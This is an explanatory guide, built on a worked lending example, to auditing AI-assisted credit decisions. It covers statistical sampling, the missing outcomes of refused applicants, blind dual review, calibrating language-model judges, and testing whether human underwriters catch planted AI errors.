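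The PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on other files, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. The lender's routing rule failed for this kind of reason when the December update renamed a data field. The PCAOB also describes a control designed for a file containing only positive amounts, which stops being effective when negative amounts appear, even though nobody has changed the program.

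A statistical model has the second problem on a much larger scale. Its errors depend on the input, and nobody can list in advance all the kinds of input it will handle badly. The auditor can read the cut-off rule and see that it treats scores of 57 and 41 alike, but nobody can tell from a language model's parameters whether it treats a nurse with one employer like a nurse with two. A correct answer for the first nurse is weak evidence about the second. The error rate can also rise when different people start to apply, even if the model hasn't changed.

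This is true even of a conventional scoring formula that always gives the same application the same score. It repeats its mistakes as consistently as its correct answers. A language model's answer to the same application can vary, which adds a further difficulty.

The lender's system contains both kinds of component. For the cut-off rule, one or two tests and evidence about changes to it are enough. To test the model's assessments, the auditor should sample real applications.

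### Drawing the sample and projecting the result

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. A computer usually picks the application numbers. IAASA describes several alternatives. In systematic selection, the auditor takes, for example, every 200th decision from a random starting point. This works unless the list has a pattern with the same interval. In haphazard selection, the auditor picks files without a system while trying to avoid bias, but cannot apply the formulas above. In block selection, the auditor takes consecutive items, such as the decisions from one week in June. This rarely supports conclusions about a whole year, because neighbouring items tend to be alike.

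The lender's auditor divides the population before sampling because the 100,000 automated decisions and the 20,000 referred to underwriters may well have different error rates. Each group becomes a stratum, a part of the population that the auditor samples separately. The auditor draws 300 decisions at random from each.

The automated sample contains 3 errors, a rate of 1%. The referred sample contains 18, a rate of 6%. An auditor who combines the samples without weighting them gets 21 errors in 600 files, or 3.5%. This figure is misleading because referred decisions make up half of the combined sample but only a sixth of the population.

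The correct method is to project each stratum's rate onto that stratum and then combine the results, as IAASA and the PCAOB instruct auditors to do with financial errors.

| | Decisions in the year | Sample | Errors found | Error rate | Projected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 100,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Referred to an underwriter | 20,000 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 1,200 |
| Whole population | 120,000 | 600 | 21 | 1.8% (weighted) | 2,200 |

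The weighted rate is 2,200 divided by 120,000, or 1.8%. If the tolerable rate were 3%, the unweighted figure would wrongly put the lender above it. However, 1.8% is only the best estimate. A common approximation gives an upper limit of 2.7% at 95% confidence, but it is unreliable when one sample contains only three errors. A more cautious method designed for small counts gives about 3.2%, so the auditor could not yet assure the board that the rate is below 3%.

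The overall figure of 1.8% also does not show that underwriters handled one decision in six but made more than half of the projected errors. This is the most useful result, because a board that saw only the overall figure might spend money on improving the model when the referred cases need attention first. These cases are probably harder, so their higher error rate does not prove that the underwriters are worse than the system.

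How the auditor divides the 600 files among the strata affects the precision of the result. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* on multiple-choice answers from the AI model GPT-5.5. They sorted the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits in which a person checked 200 answers. When they split the 200 equally among the strata, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When they made each sample proportional to the size of its stratum, the error fell to 2.46 points. A few strata held most of the answers, so an equal split wasted much of the work on small ones.

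An equal split suits this lender better than a proportional one because the auditor wants a conclusion about the underwriters' cases as well as the total. With a proportional split of 500 automated files and 100 referred ones, the typical error in the overall rate would be about half a percentage point, almost the same as with 300 of each. But the typical error for referred decisions would be 2.4 points instead of 1.4.

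Choi and colleagues also show that the information used to form strata need not be accurate. The models they tested were often overconfident, but the estimates were still sound because people checked a random sample from every stratum and the calculation weighted the strata correctly. The lender's auditor could form strata from the system's own scores without assuming they are accurate.

After counting the errors, the auditor looks for causes. The 18 errors might include 11 applicants with two jobs. The FRC notes that when errors share a feature like this, auditors may identify every item with that feature and extend their work to those items. This is a good way to find the other people affected. The extra errors should not go into the 6% rate, though, because the auditor did not pick those items at random.

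Managers may object that a particular error was a one-off and should not count. The FRC lets auditors exclude an error on these grounds only in "extremely rare circumstances". Even then, the auditor must do further work, and not just rely on the credit department's explanation, to become highly certain that the error does not represent the rest of the population.

### What targeted samples can and cannot show

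Auditors also have good reason to pick suspicious-looking files. Suppose a fault affects 120 of the lender's 120,000 decisions, or 0.1%. A random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. But if 100 of the 120 involve applicants with two jobs, and the lender had 2,000 such applicants, the rate in that group is 5%. A random sample of 59 files from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision.

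Complaints, overrides and decisions with scores close to the cut-off are obvious places to start. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a paper on auditing language models for fairness, includes a selection rule for the last group. The rule gives priority to cases with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the model's score for the case, expressed as a probability. This value is greatest when p is one half. At the lender, the auditor would look for scores near 60, so the list would have included the woman's refusal, which had a score of 57.

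Samples of complaints or overrides cannot be used to estimate the error rate for all decisions. If 40 of 200 complaints are justified, the auditor has found 40 wrong decisions, but the 20% rate applies only to the complaints. People who do not know that the lender made a mistake will not complain, and people who were wrongly approved for a loan rarely do. Similarly, an auditor who finds nothing wrong with the overrides has still not tested whether underwriters accepted bad recommendations in other cases.

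A targeted sample can be used to estimate the overall error rate only if the auditor knows every decision's chance of selection. Suppose 5,000 automated decisions have scores near the cut-off and 95,000 do not. The auditor draws 250 at random from each group and finds 25 errors in the first and one in the second. Each error near the cut-off represents 20 decisions, because the auditor read one file in 20. The single error in the other group represents 380. The estimated total is 500 + 380 = 880 errors, or about 0.9% of automated decisions, although 5.2% of the files read contained an error. The estimate is unbiased, but one file accounts for 380 of the 880 errors, so another sample could give a quite different total.

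*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used this approach to check how models had classified 26,279 passages from company filings. The main part of the audit covered 250 of the 2,929 passages that the models had marked as positive (about one in 12) and 350 of the 22,703 that received no positive votes (about one in 65). The researchers recorded the selection probabilities and the matching weights, so they could sample more heavily where they expected mistakes and still estimate a rate for the full set.

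Checking a random sample of the apparently safe cases shows how many the targeting criteria missed. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of decisions by clinical AI systems, 23% of the decisions met criteria for referral to a senior reviewer. Senior reviewers also examined a random sample of the rest and changed the classification of validity or potential harm for 2% of that sample.

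Continuous monitoring has a different goal. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a reviewer sees decisions one at a time, each with a confidence score, and chooses which to check. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review below a set limit while checking as few decisions as possible. This approach suits a second-line team that wants to stop bad refusals before they go out. But the team learns whether a decision was wrong only by checking it, so it cannot assume that the high-confidence cases it skips are right.

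### Comparing two groups of applicants

An auditor may also want to know whether the lender treats two groups differently, which can require a far larger sample than estimating one overall rate. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for one group and 50% for the other. The auditor first chooses acceptable error rates for the test. A 5% two-sided test will wrongly show a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time when there is none. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real 10-point difference four times in five.

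The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With 60% and 50%, the formula gives about 385, and slightly different versions give a few more, so the auditor should plan for about 390 in each group. If the rates were 60% and 55%, the auditor would need about 1,530 in each, because halving the difference makes the required sample roughly four times as large.

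Finding no significant difference in a small comparison is therefore little reassurance. With 50 applicants in each group, the same test would miss a 10-point difference more than four times in five.

A simple random sample is also inefficient if one group is small. If that group makes up 10% of applicants, the auditor would have to draw about 3,900 files to get 390 from it. Sampling each group separately is easier. In its experiments, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes half of every audit sample from each group, regardless of the groups' shares of the population. The auditor must then weight each group's results by its true share when calculating any overall rate.

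If the lender already records each applicant's group, the auditor can compare approval rates across all 120,000 decisions and doesn't need a sample. Sampling is useful when someone has to establish group membership by hand, or when the auditor is comparing error rates, which requires a person to judge each file. Error rates are usually low, which makes differences harder to detect. To distinguish a 4% rate from a 2% rate with the same test, the auditor would need about 1,140 files in each group. With or without sampling, a difference in approval rates is only a reason to investigate further, because the groups may differ in income, debts or other relevant ways.

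### Can software check every decision?

Some auditors hope that software will make much of this sampling unnecessary. *From sample based testing to continuous assurance*, published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors, argues that AI tools can test every contract or transaction continuously and leave auditors more time for judgement. The FRC also accepts that software can test an entire population instead of a sample. But the seven firms in its 2023 review still relied heavily on sampling, even though they had data-analysis tools.

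For some questions, checking every decision is clearly better than sampling. If the lender's records are complete, a short program can find every score below 60 that did not lead to a recommendation to refuse, or every refusal letter without a reason. It could also have caught the routing failure in December by looking for applications with conflicting income figures that never reached an underwriter. Because these tests cover every record, their results have no sampling error.

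An auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious problem. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, which includes choosing the wrong test or failing to recognise an error, and separates it from sampling risk, which comes from looking at only some items. A program that checked the score, the recommendation and the letter in all 120,000 files would not have flagged the refusal of the woman with two jobs. It would have found the fault only if someone had thought to make it compare the application form with the input that the model received.

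Testing every row in a table is not much use if the table is wrong or incomplete. The PCAOB's amendments in the Federal Register (2024) specify how auditors should evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form, and emphasise controls over information technology.

The lender could instead use a second AI model to judge whether each decision was right. This would cover questions that a simple rule cannot, but the model would make mistakes. Suppose 2% of the lender's 120,000 decisions are wrong, and the model rejects 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. It would reject 1,440 of the 2,400 wrong decisions, but also 5,880 right ones. The apparent error rate would be 6.1%, about three times the true rate, and about four out of five rejections would be false alarms.

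Choi and colleagues give the correction. If q is the share of decisions that the judge accepts, s is the share of right decisions that it accepts, and α is the share of wrong decisions that it accepts, then

true share of right decisions = (q − α) / (s − α)

In the example, the judge accepts 93.9% of all decisions, and (0.939 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) gives the correct answer of 98%. But the auditor has to estimate s and α from files that people have already judged, and small errors in these estimates have large effects. An auditor who estimated s at 94% instead of 95% would calculate an error rate of 0.2% instead of 2%. Running the judge on more decisions cannot fix this, because it improves only the estimate of q.

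Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and found that this rarely saved human work. Even with unlimited automated judgements, only six of 56 pairings needed fewer human-checked answers to calibrate the judge than to check a random sample directly. On a second set of questions, which included images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human checks as a direct audit. Most judges were good at accepting right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones.

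These were multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over exactly to credit files. Calibration may well be harder at the lender, because wrong decisions are rare. If 2% of decisions are wrong, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen files to find 100 wrong decisions for estimating α. Complaints would supply wrong decisions faster, but those mistakes might be easier for the judge to detect than the ones nobody complained about.

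## How to judge whether a sampled decision was right

The lender's auditor found 18 errors in 300 referred files and 3 in 300 automated ones. Both counts depend on what the auditor compared each decision with and how reliably the reviewers compared them. For instance, the decision to refuse the woman with two jobs passes some reasonable tests and fails others.

### Four yardsticks

A decision is easiest to judge against a written rule. The woman's score was below the lender's cut-off, so refusing her followed the rule. Reviewers can check compliance with a rule like this quickly and will nearly always agree. But the rule may be a bad one, or the lender may apply a good rule to the wrong data, as it did here. Credit policies also contain phrases such as "stable income", which two careful people may read differently.

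An experienced underwriter could instead review the whole file and make a fresh decision. They would see both jobs on the form and might well approve the loan. But experts disagree with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians who rated the same 50 items agreed only moderately. A fresh decision that differs from the original therefore doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

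The later outcome is a fact rather than an opinion, but luck affects it. On average, one in 20 borrowers with a 5% risk of default will default, and lending to that borrower may still have been a sound decision. Outcomes are more informative for groups. If 12% of such borrowers default, the lender has misjudged the risk. Outcomes also take time to appear, so an auditor working in March can't use them to judge loans made in December. The recorded outcome may also be only a proxy for the one that matters. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed.

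An auditor can also compare similar cases. A lender might let one couple explain a mistaken entry in their credit report but refuse another couple over the same kind of entry without asking for an explanation. US bank examiners treat such a difference in treatment as possible discrimination. However, comparing similar cases can miss an error that affects all of them. The December version dropped the second job of every applicant who had one, so comparing those applicants with one another would not reveal the error.

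For the referred files, the auditor could combine the first two yardsticks and define an error as a decision that no underwriter could reasonably reach by applying the written policy to everything the applicant submitted. The decision to refuse the woman is an error by this test, because the only stated reason was unstable income and her form explains the payments that looked irregular.

### Refused applicants have no repayment record

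Another weakness of judging decisions by their outcomes is that some decisions prevent the outcome from being observed. When a lender refuses someone a loan, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name and used bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

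Repayment data from approved loans can leave the default rate among all applicants very uncertain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender, which made 53,367 loans and turned down the rest. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of those loans, or 16%. From the repayment data alone, we can conclude only that the default rate for all applicants would have been between about 2%, if every refused applicant had repaid, and 89%, if every one had defaulted.

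In lending, outcomes are missing only for refused applicants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI system would have refused someone a loan officer approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no record to check when the system would have approved someone the officer refused. Auditors who rely on outcomes therefore find bad loans, which cost the lender money, but miss wrong refusals, which harm applicants.

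The most direct remedy is to approve a few applicants at random and see whether they repay. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had a sample of randomly approved loans, which is rare because lenders expect to lose money on them. They found that testing a credit model only on previously accepted applicants gives misleading results, usually too favourable. A lender could limit the cost by approving, say, one in 50 applicants with scores just below the cut-off. Approving applicants with much lower scores would mean lending to people who probably can't repay, which could harm them as well as the lender.

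Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. At the lender, one underwriter might approve 80% of her files and a colleague only 60%, even though files are assigned to them at random. The auditor takes the lenient underwriter's approvals and removes the quarter that the AI system ranks as riskiest, which leaves 60% of her files. Every remaining applicant received a loan, so the auditor knows who repaid. If 4% of them defaulted, against 6% of the strict underwriter's borrowers, the system's selection was better than the strict underwriter's at the same approval rate.

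Contraction works only if files are assigned to underwriters almost at random, and it provides no information about applicants whom every underwriter refuses. It also can't be used to check the lender's 100,000 automated decisions, because they all come from a single system with a single cut-off, and there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with.

Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that it has "modest potential" to improve credit models. Bücker (2026) explains one reason in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, which re-examines an analysis he had co-written of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applications, of which 169 ended in default. The method needed a characteristic that predicted repayment but had no separate influence on the bank's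 decision. The original analysis used the number of months at the current address, which had almost no connection with repayment. None of the bank's other 12 characteristics met both conditions either. This is unsurprising because a bank that finds a good predictor of repayment will use it to decide.

An auditor can also report a range instead of a single estimate. If a proposed version of the system would approve 500 people whom the lender refused, those loans would produce between 0 and 500 defaults. The auditor can narrow the range by making an assumption, such as a limit on how much riskier refused applicants are than accepted ones with similar records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applied this approach to data from a large Australian bank. Different assumptions led to meaningfully different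 risk estimates, so the auditor should state the assumption next to the result.

All these remedies concern groups of applicants. To judge one refusal, someone still has to read the file.

### Blind review by two people

The auditor writes a rubric for judging the files before anyone opens them. In it, the auditor defines an error, lists the documents to read and explains what reviewers should do when a document is missing. The auditor also has to specify which information counts, because the decision to refuse the woman looks reasonable on the data the system received but not on the data she supplied. Testing the rubric on a few files outside the sample will usually expose unclear wording.

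Reviewers then decide each case before they see the AI system's score, the text it generated or the underwriter's decision. The auditor should also hide whether the loan was repaid, because a reviewer who knows that it went bad will look for warning signs.

Seeing the AI's findings before making an assessment can affect a reviewer's judgment. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings at once with others who saw them only after recording a provisional assessment. The first group agreed with the AI more often, even when the AI was wrong.

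*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong suggestions influence radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so these percentages don't apply to credit files, but they give little reason to think that seniority protects a reviewer.

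The effect can be much smaller. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated labels showed only a weak tendency to under-report errors. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and performance bonuses made no meaningful difference. Showing reviewers the system's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer from a model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

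Reviewers can look at the AI's output after they have recorded a decision, since it may help them notice something they overlooked. This happened to some trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Others changed only their confidence, mostly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. The auditor should therefore keep the reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the output, and ask for a reason whenever they differ.

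Two people review each file separately. If they disagree, a third person decides, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. The auditor keeps the original answers because they show how often the rubric led both reviewers to the same answer. For the lender's 300 referred files, the original answers might look like this.

| | Reviewer B: right | Reviewer B: error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: right** | 270 | 10 | 280 |
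| **Reviewer A: error** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 278 | 22 | 300 |

The adjudicator upholds six of the 18 disputed errors, which makes 18 errors in all.

The reviewers agreed on 282 files, or 94%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each call nearly everything right will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

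Chance agreement is the probability that both reviewers would give the same verdict if each kept the same totals but picked files at random. Here it is (280/300 × 278/300) for "right" plus (20/300 × 22/300) for "error", or about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At least one reviewer called 30 files errors, but both reviewers called only 12 of them errors, so 0.54 seems a fair description of their agreement.

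Kappa can seem too low when errors are rare. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.93 for the same table. An auditor who chose between them after the review could make the reviewers' agreement look mediocre or excellent, so the report should include all four counts from the table. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* attributes its two clinicians' kappa of 0.47 partly to this effect. Their AC1 was only 0.50, though, so most of the disagreement seems to have been real.

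### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The auditor can allow for this by estimating two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the review flags as errors, and specificity is the share of right decisions that it passes. The observed error rate combines real errors that the review caught with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

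Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Choi and colleagues used this correction for AI judges, but wrote it in terms of right answers instead of errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

If the lender's review has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, the 6% error rate for referred cases rises to (0.06 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.59, or 8.5%, which is about 1,700 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,200. The 1% rate for automated cases falls to zero, because a review that wrongly flags one right decision in 100 would produce three false alarms in 300 faultless files, the same number of errors the auditor found.

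A careful auditor would have someone recheck those three files and a random sample of the files that passed. Rechecking just the flagged files can only lower the error count, because nobody looks again for errors that the review missed.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the auditor needs files with known answers. A panel of senior underwriters could decide the answers for some files in advance, and the auditor could mix these into the reviewers' pile. The correction then estimates what the panel would have found, including the panel's mistakes, and it adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the sample and the files with known answers. With 100 known errors and 100 known right decisions, the 95% interval for the referred cases runs from about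 1.4% to 14.5%. If the review does miss four errors in ten, 8.5% is a better estimate than 6%, but it is still far from exact.

Missed errors also increase the number of files an auditor must read before accepting a clean result. If reviewers catch every error, 59 files with no errors found are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors and raise no false alarms, they flag 3% of files when the error rate is 5%, so the auditor needs 99 files. For a 1% error rate, the number rises from 299 to 498.

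A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they will catch 84%. The second reviewer adds much less if both tend to miss the same errors.

### Language models as judges

A large language model (LLM) could apply the rubric to thousands of files at little cost. Many researchers have compared LLM judges with human experts, especially in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.59. In another, a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

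Agreement depends heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting information, and 0.64 to 0.79 for judging summaries and reports. Agreement can also vary widely within a single rubric. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), where models judged replies to users showing signs of psychosis, kappa ranged from 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another. A lender would therefore do better to test a judge on each criterion separately. A model may be good at checking whether a refusal letter matches the recorded reason but poor at deciding whether someone's income is stable.

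In favourable cases, a judge can agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between a judge and the combined verdict of five experts. But authors can overstate the agreement they find. *AppellateGen* (2026), which checked a judge against four legal experts on 50 cases, calls a kappa of 0.452 "substantial", although it is moderate on the usual scale.

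The direction of an AI judge's mistakes also matters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 passed 17 of 50 items that the stricter clinician had failed. An audit that relied on such a judge would report too few errors. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) lists other biases found in 2023. AI judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. The auditor should hide the original system's assessment from an AI judge for the same reason as from a human one.

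Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The evidence is mixed on whether using different providers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. An auditor therefore can't assume that judges are independent because they come from different providers.

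The judge and the system under review raise the same concern, because both might treat payments from an unlisted employer as a sign of unstable income. Like a human reviewer, the judge also needs the original application form, because the stored input leaves out the woman's second job.

Lee and colleagues worked out when an AI judge calibrated on human-labelled files gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than those labels alone. Their condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 95% when the true error rate is 6%, and about 98% when it is 2%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier test.

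The calibration files may contain a different proportion of errors from the files under audit, as long as the judge recognises errors equally well in both, which is a strong assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, but acknowledged that nobody had tested the model's error rates on pairs written by two humans. At the lender, a judge calibrated on November files would not have been tested on applications with a missing job. Its sensitivity could be much lower in December, and the auditor would need newly labelled December files to find out.

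## Testing whether human review changes decisions

An underwriter signed off all 20,000 of the lender's referred decisions that year, including the refusal of the woman with two jobs and all 18 errors in the auditor's sample of 300. Those sign-offs would satisfy a control that requires an underwriter to approve every referred decision, but they show only that someone using an underwriter's account clicked a button. The auditor still has to find out how often underwriters corrected wrong recommendations and how often they overturned right ones.

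Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to check this in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether reviewers have had training, whether they know about automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output), and whether the system has a stop button. The lender could tick all three boxes even if its underwriters never disagreed with the system. The auditor can instead test the control itself by measuring whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs, which takes more work and some skill in running experiments.

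### What override rates can and cannot show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. The auditor can calculate it from the log, but it is hard to interpret on its own. The table shows four invented teams, each of which reviewed 1,000 recommendations.

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Override rate | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
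|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2% | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 100 | 2% | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| C | 200 | 20% | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 20% | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Teams A and B have the same low override rate, but A had little to correct and caught nearly all of it, while B let 85 wrong recommendations through. Team C overrides often because its AI system is poor. Team D overrides just as often and ends up with ten times as many wrong decisions as the system would have made alone. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate even less useful, because underwriters could meet it by changing a few decisions at random.

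The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested in June 2026 that firms track overrides and analyse patterns in them. For AI agents, its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), recommends investigating both reviewers who approve everything and overrides that point to a widespread problem with the agent.

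To calculate separate override rates for right and wrong recommendations, the auditor needs to know which recommendations were right. The blind review of the 300 referred files can show this. Suppose, for simplicity, that each file had only one acceptable answer and that the system recommended the wrong one in 30 files. The underwriters overrode 21 of the 30 wrong recommendations (70%) and 9 of the 270 right ones (3.3%). They therefore missed nine errors and introduced nine, which makes the 18 errors in the sample. Without review there would have been 30, so the underwriters cut the error rate from 10% to 6%.

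This is good evidence that the review helps. It also suggests that telling underwriters to be more suspicious of the system could backfire, since half the remaining errors came from wrongly overriding it.

The split does not show how the underwriters would have decided without a recommendation. To find out, the lender could hide the recommendation on one in 20 files, chosen at random, and compare the error rates with and without it. If underwriters working alone got only 4% wrong, the system's advice would be making their decisions worse.

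### Time, workload and differences between underwriters

Review times are most useful when they are very short. An underwriter who confirms a refusal 40 seconds after opening a file with three months of bank statements can't have read the statements.

The auditor should also work out how much time the underwriters could have spent on each file. The 20,000 referred files come to about 1,670 a month. Five underwriters each work 20 days a month, so each gets about 17 files a day and has 25 minutes per file in a seven-hour day. If two of them are away in December, the other three have 15 minutes, half the time the auditor allows for reading a file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical staff who assess tissue samples, found signs that time pressure strengthens the influence of AI advice. The auditor could therefore compare how often the underwriters overrode wrong recommendations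 on busy and quiet days.

The design of the screen can also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If the lender's underwriters can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, the extra effort alone will probably lead them to accept some wrong recommendations.

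Differences between underwriters are another warning sign. If one underwriter overrides 2% of recommendations and a colleague overrides 18% of a similar set, at least one of them is overriding too rarely or too often. The auditor first has to check how the lender assigns files, because the colleague may get the harder ones. Giving both underwriters the same files avoids this problem.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

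The auditor's sample of 300 contained only 30 wrong recommendations, so the 70% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 85%. Seeded errors, which are known wrong AI outputs that the auditor places in the workflow, give more information per file, so the auditor decides to plant 50.

The auditor starts by choosing which errors to include in the test. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system did not flag. The test should cover both. In one case, the system recommends refusal because of a debt the applicant has already repaid. In another, it recommends approval without mentioning that the payslips belong to someone else. Senior underwriters confirm that a careful colleague could find each error in the documents on screen.

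The auditor builds the cases from old files with new names and details, so that no real applicant is waiting for an answer. Another 50 test files contain correct recommendations, so the auditor can see whether underwriters can tell good advice from bad or simply override many recommendations.

The test should not affect anyone outside it. Each test file carries a marker that underwriters can't see, and separate software intercepts the decision before it can trigger a letter, a payment or a report to a credit bureau. The auditor checks that the interception works on dummy files before the test begins. During the test, someone outside the credit department watches the queue and can stop the test. The marker also keeps test files out of the lender's statistics and any data it uses to improve the system. If the auditor altered the recommendations on live applications instead, the lender would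 have to hold every decision until someone had decided the case from correct information, and the delay could harm an applicant.

The files then arrive over several weeks, mixed with ordinary work and spread across the underwriters. The auditor decides in advance what counts as catching the planted error. The underwriter must identify the error and either reject the recommendation or escalate the file. Rejecting the recommendation for an unrelated reason does not count.

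Suppose the underwriters catch 30 of the 50 seeded errors. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. If the lender had set a minimum of 80%, its review has clearly failed. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the auditor would need around 370 seeded errors. The 45% to 74% interval also assumes that the 50 results are independent, which is doubtful if five people handled all of them.

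The overall detection rate also depends on which errors the auditor chose. The underwriters might have caught 18 of 20 obvious mistakes, such as a wrong loan amount, but only 12 of 30 that required reading the bank statements. If most of the system's real errors are of the harder kind, the detection rate in ordinary work is closer to 40% than to the overall 60%. The test also can't cover kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

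The results are not precise enough to rank individual underwriters. If an underwriter catches six errors out of ten, the confidence interval for their catch rate is about 26% to 88%.

Underwriters who know a test is running may read more carefully than usual, so the result may be better than their normal work. However, secrecy is hard to maintain, and staff may resent it when they find out. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that test files will appear from time to time, without saying when. If the lender runs the tests all year, any extra care becomes part of the normal review, but the measured detection rate no longer applies once the tests stop.

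The auditor should also look for signs that underwriters recognised the test files, such as unusually long reading times or a sudden rise in escalations. An odd application number could give a file away, and colleagues may warn one another. Using each file only once makes recognition less likely. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, though staff changes and software updates, such as the lender's in December, are obvious occasions.

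### Experiments on over-reliance

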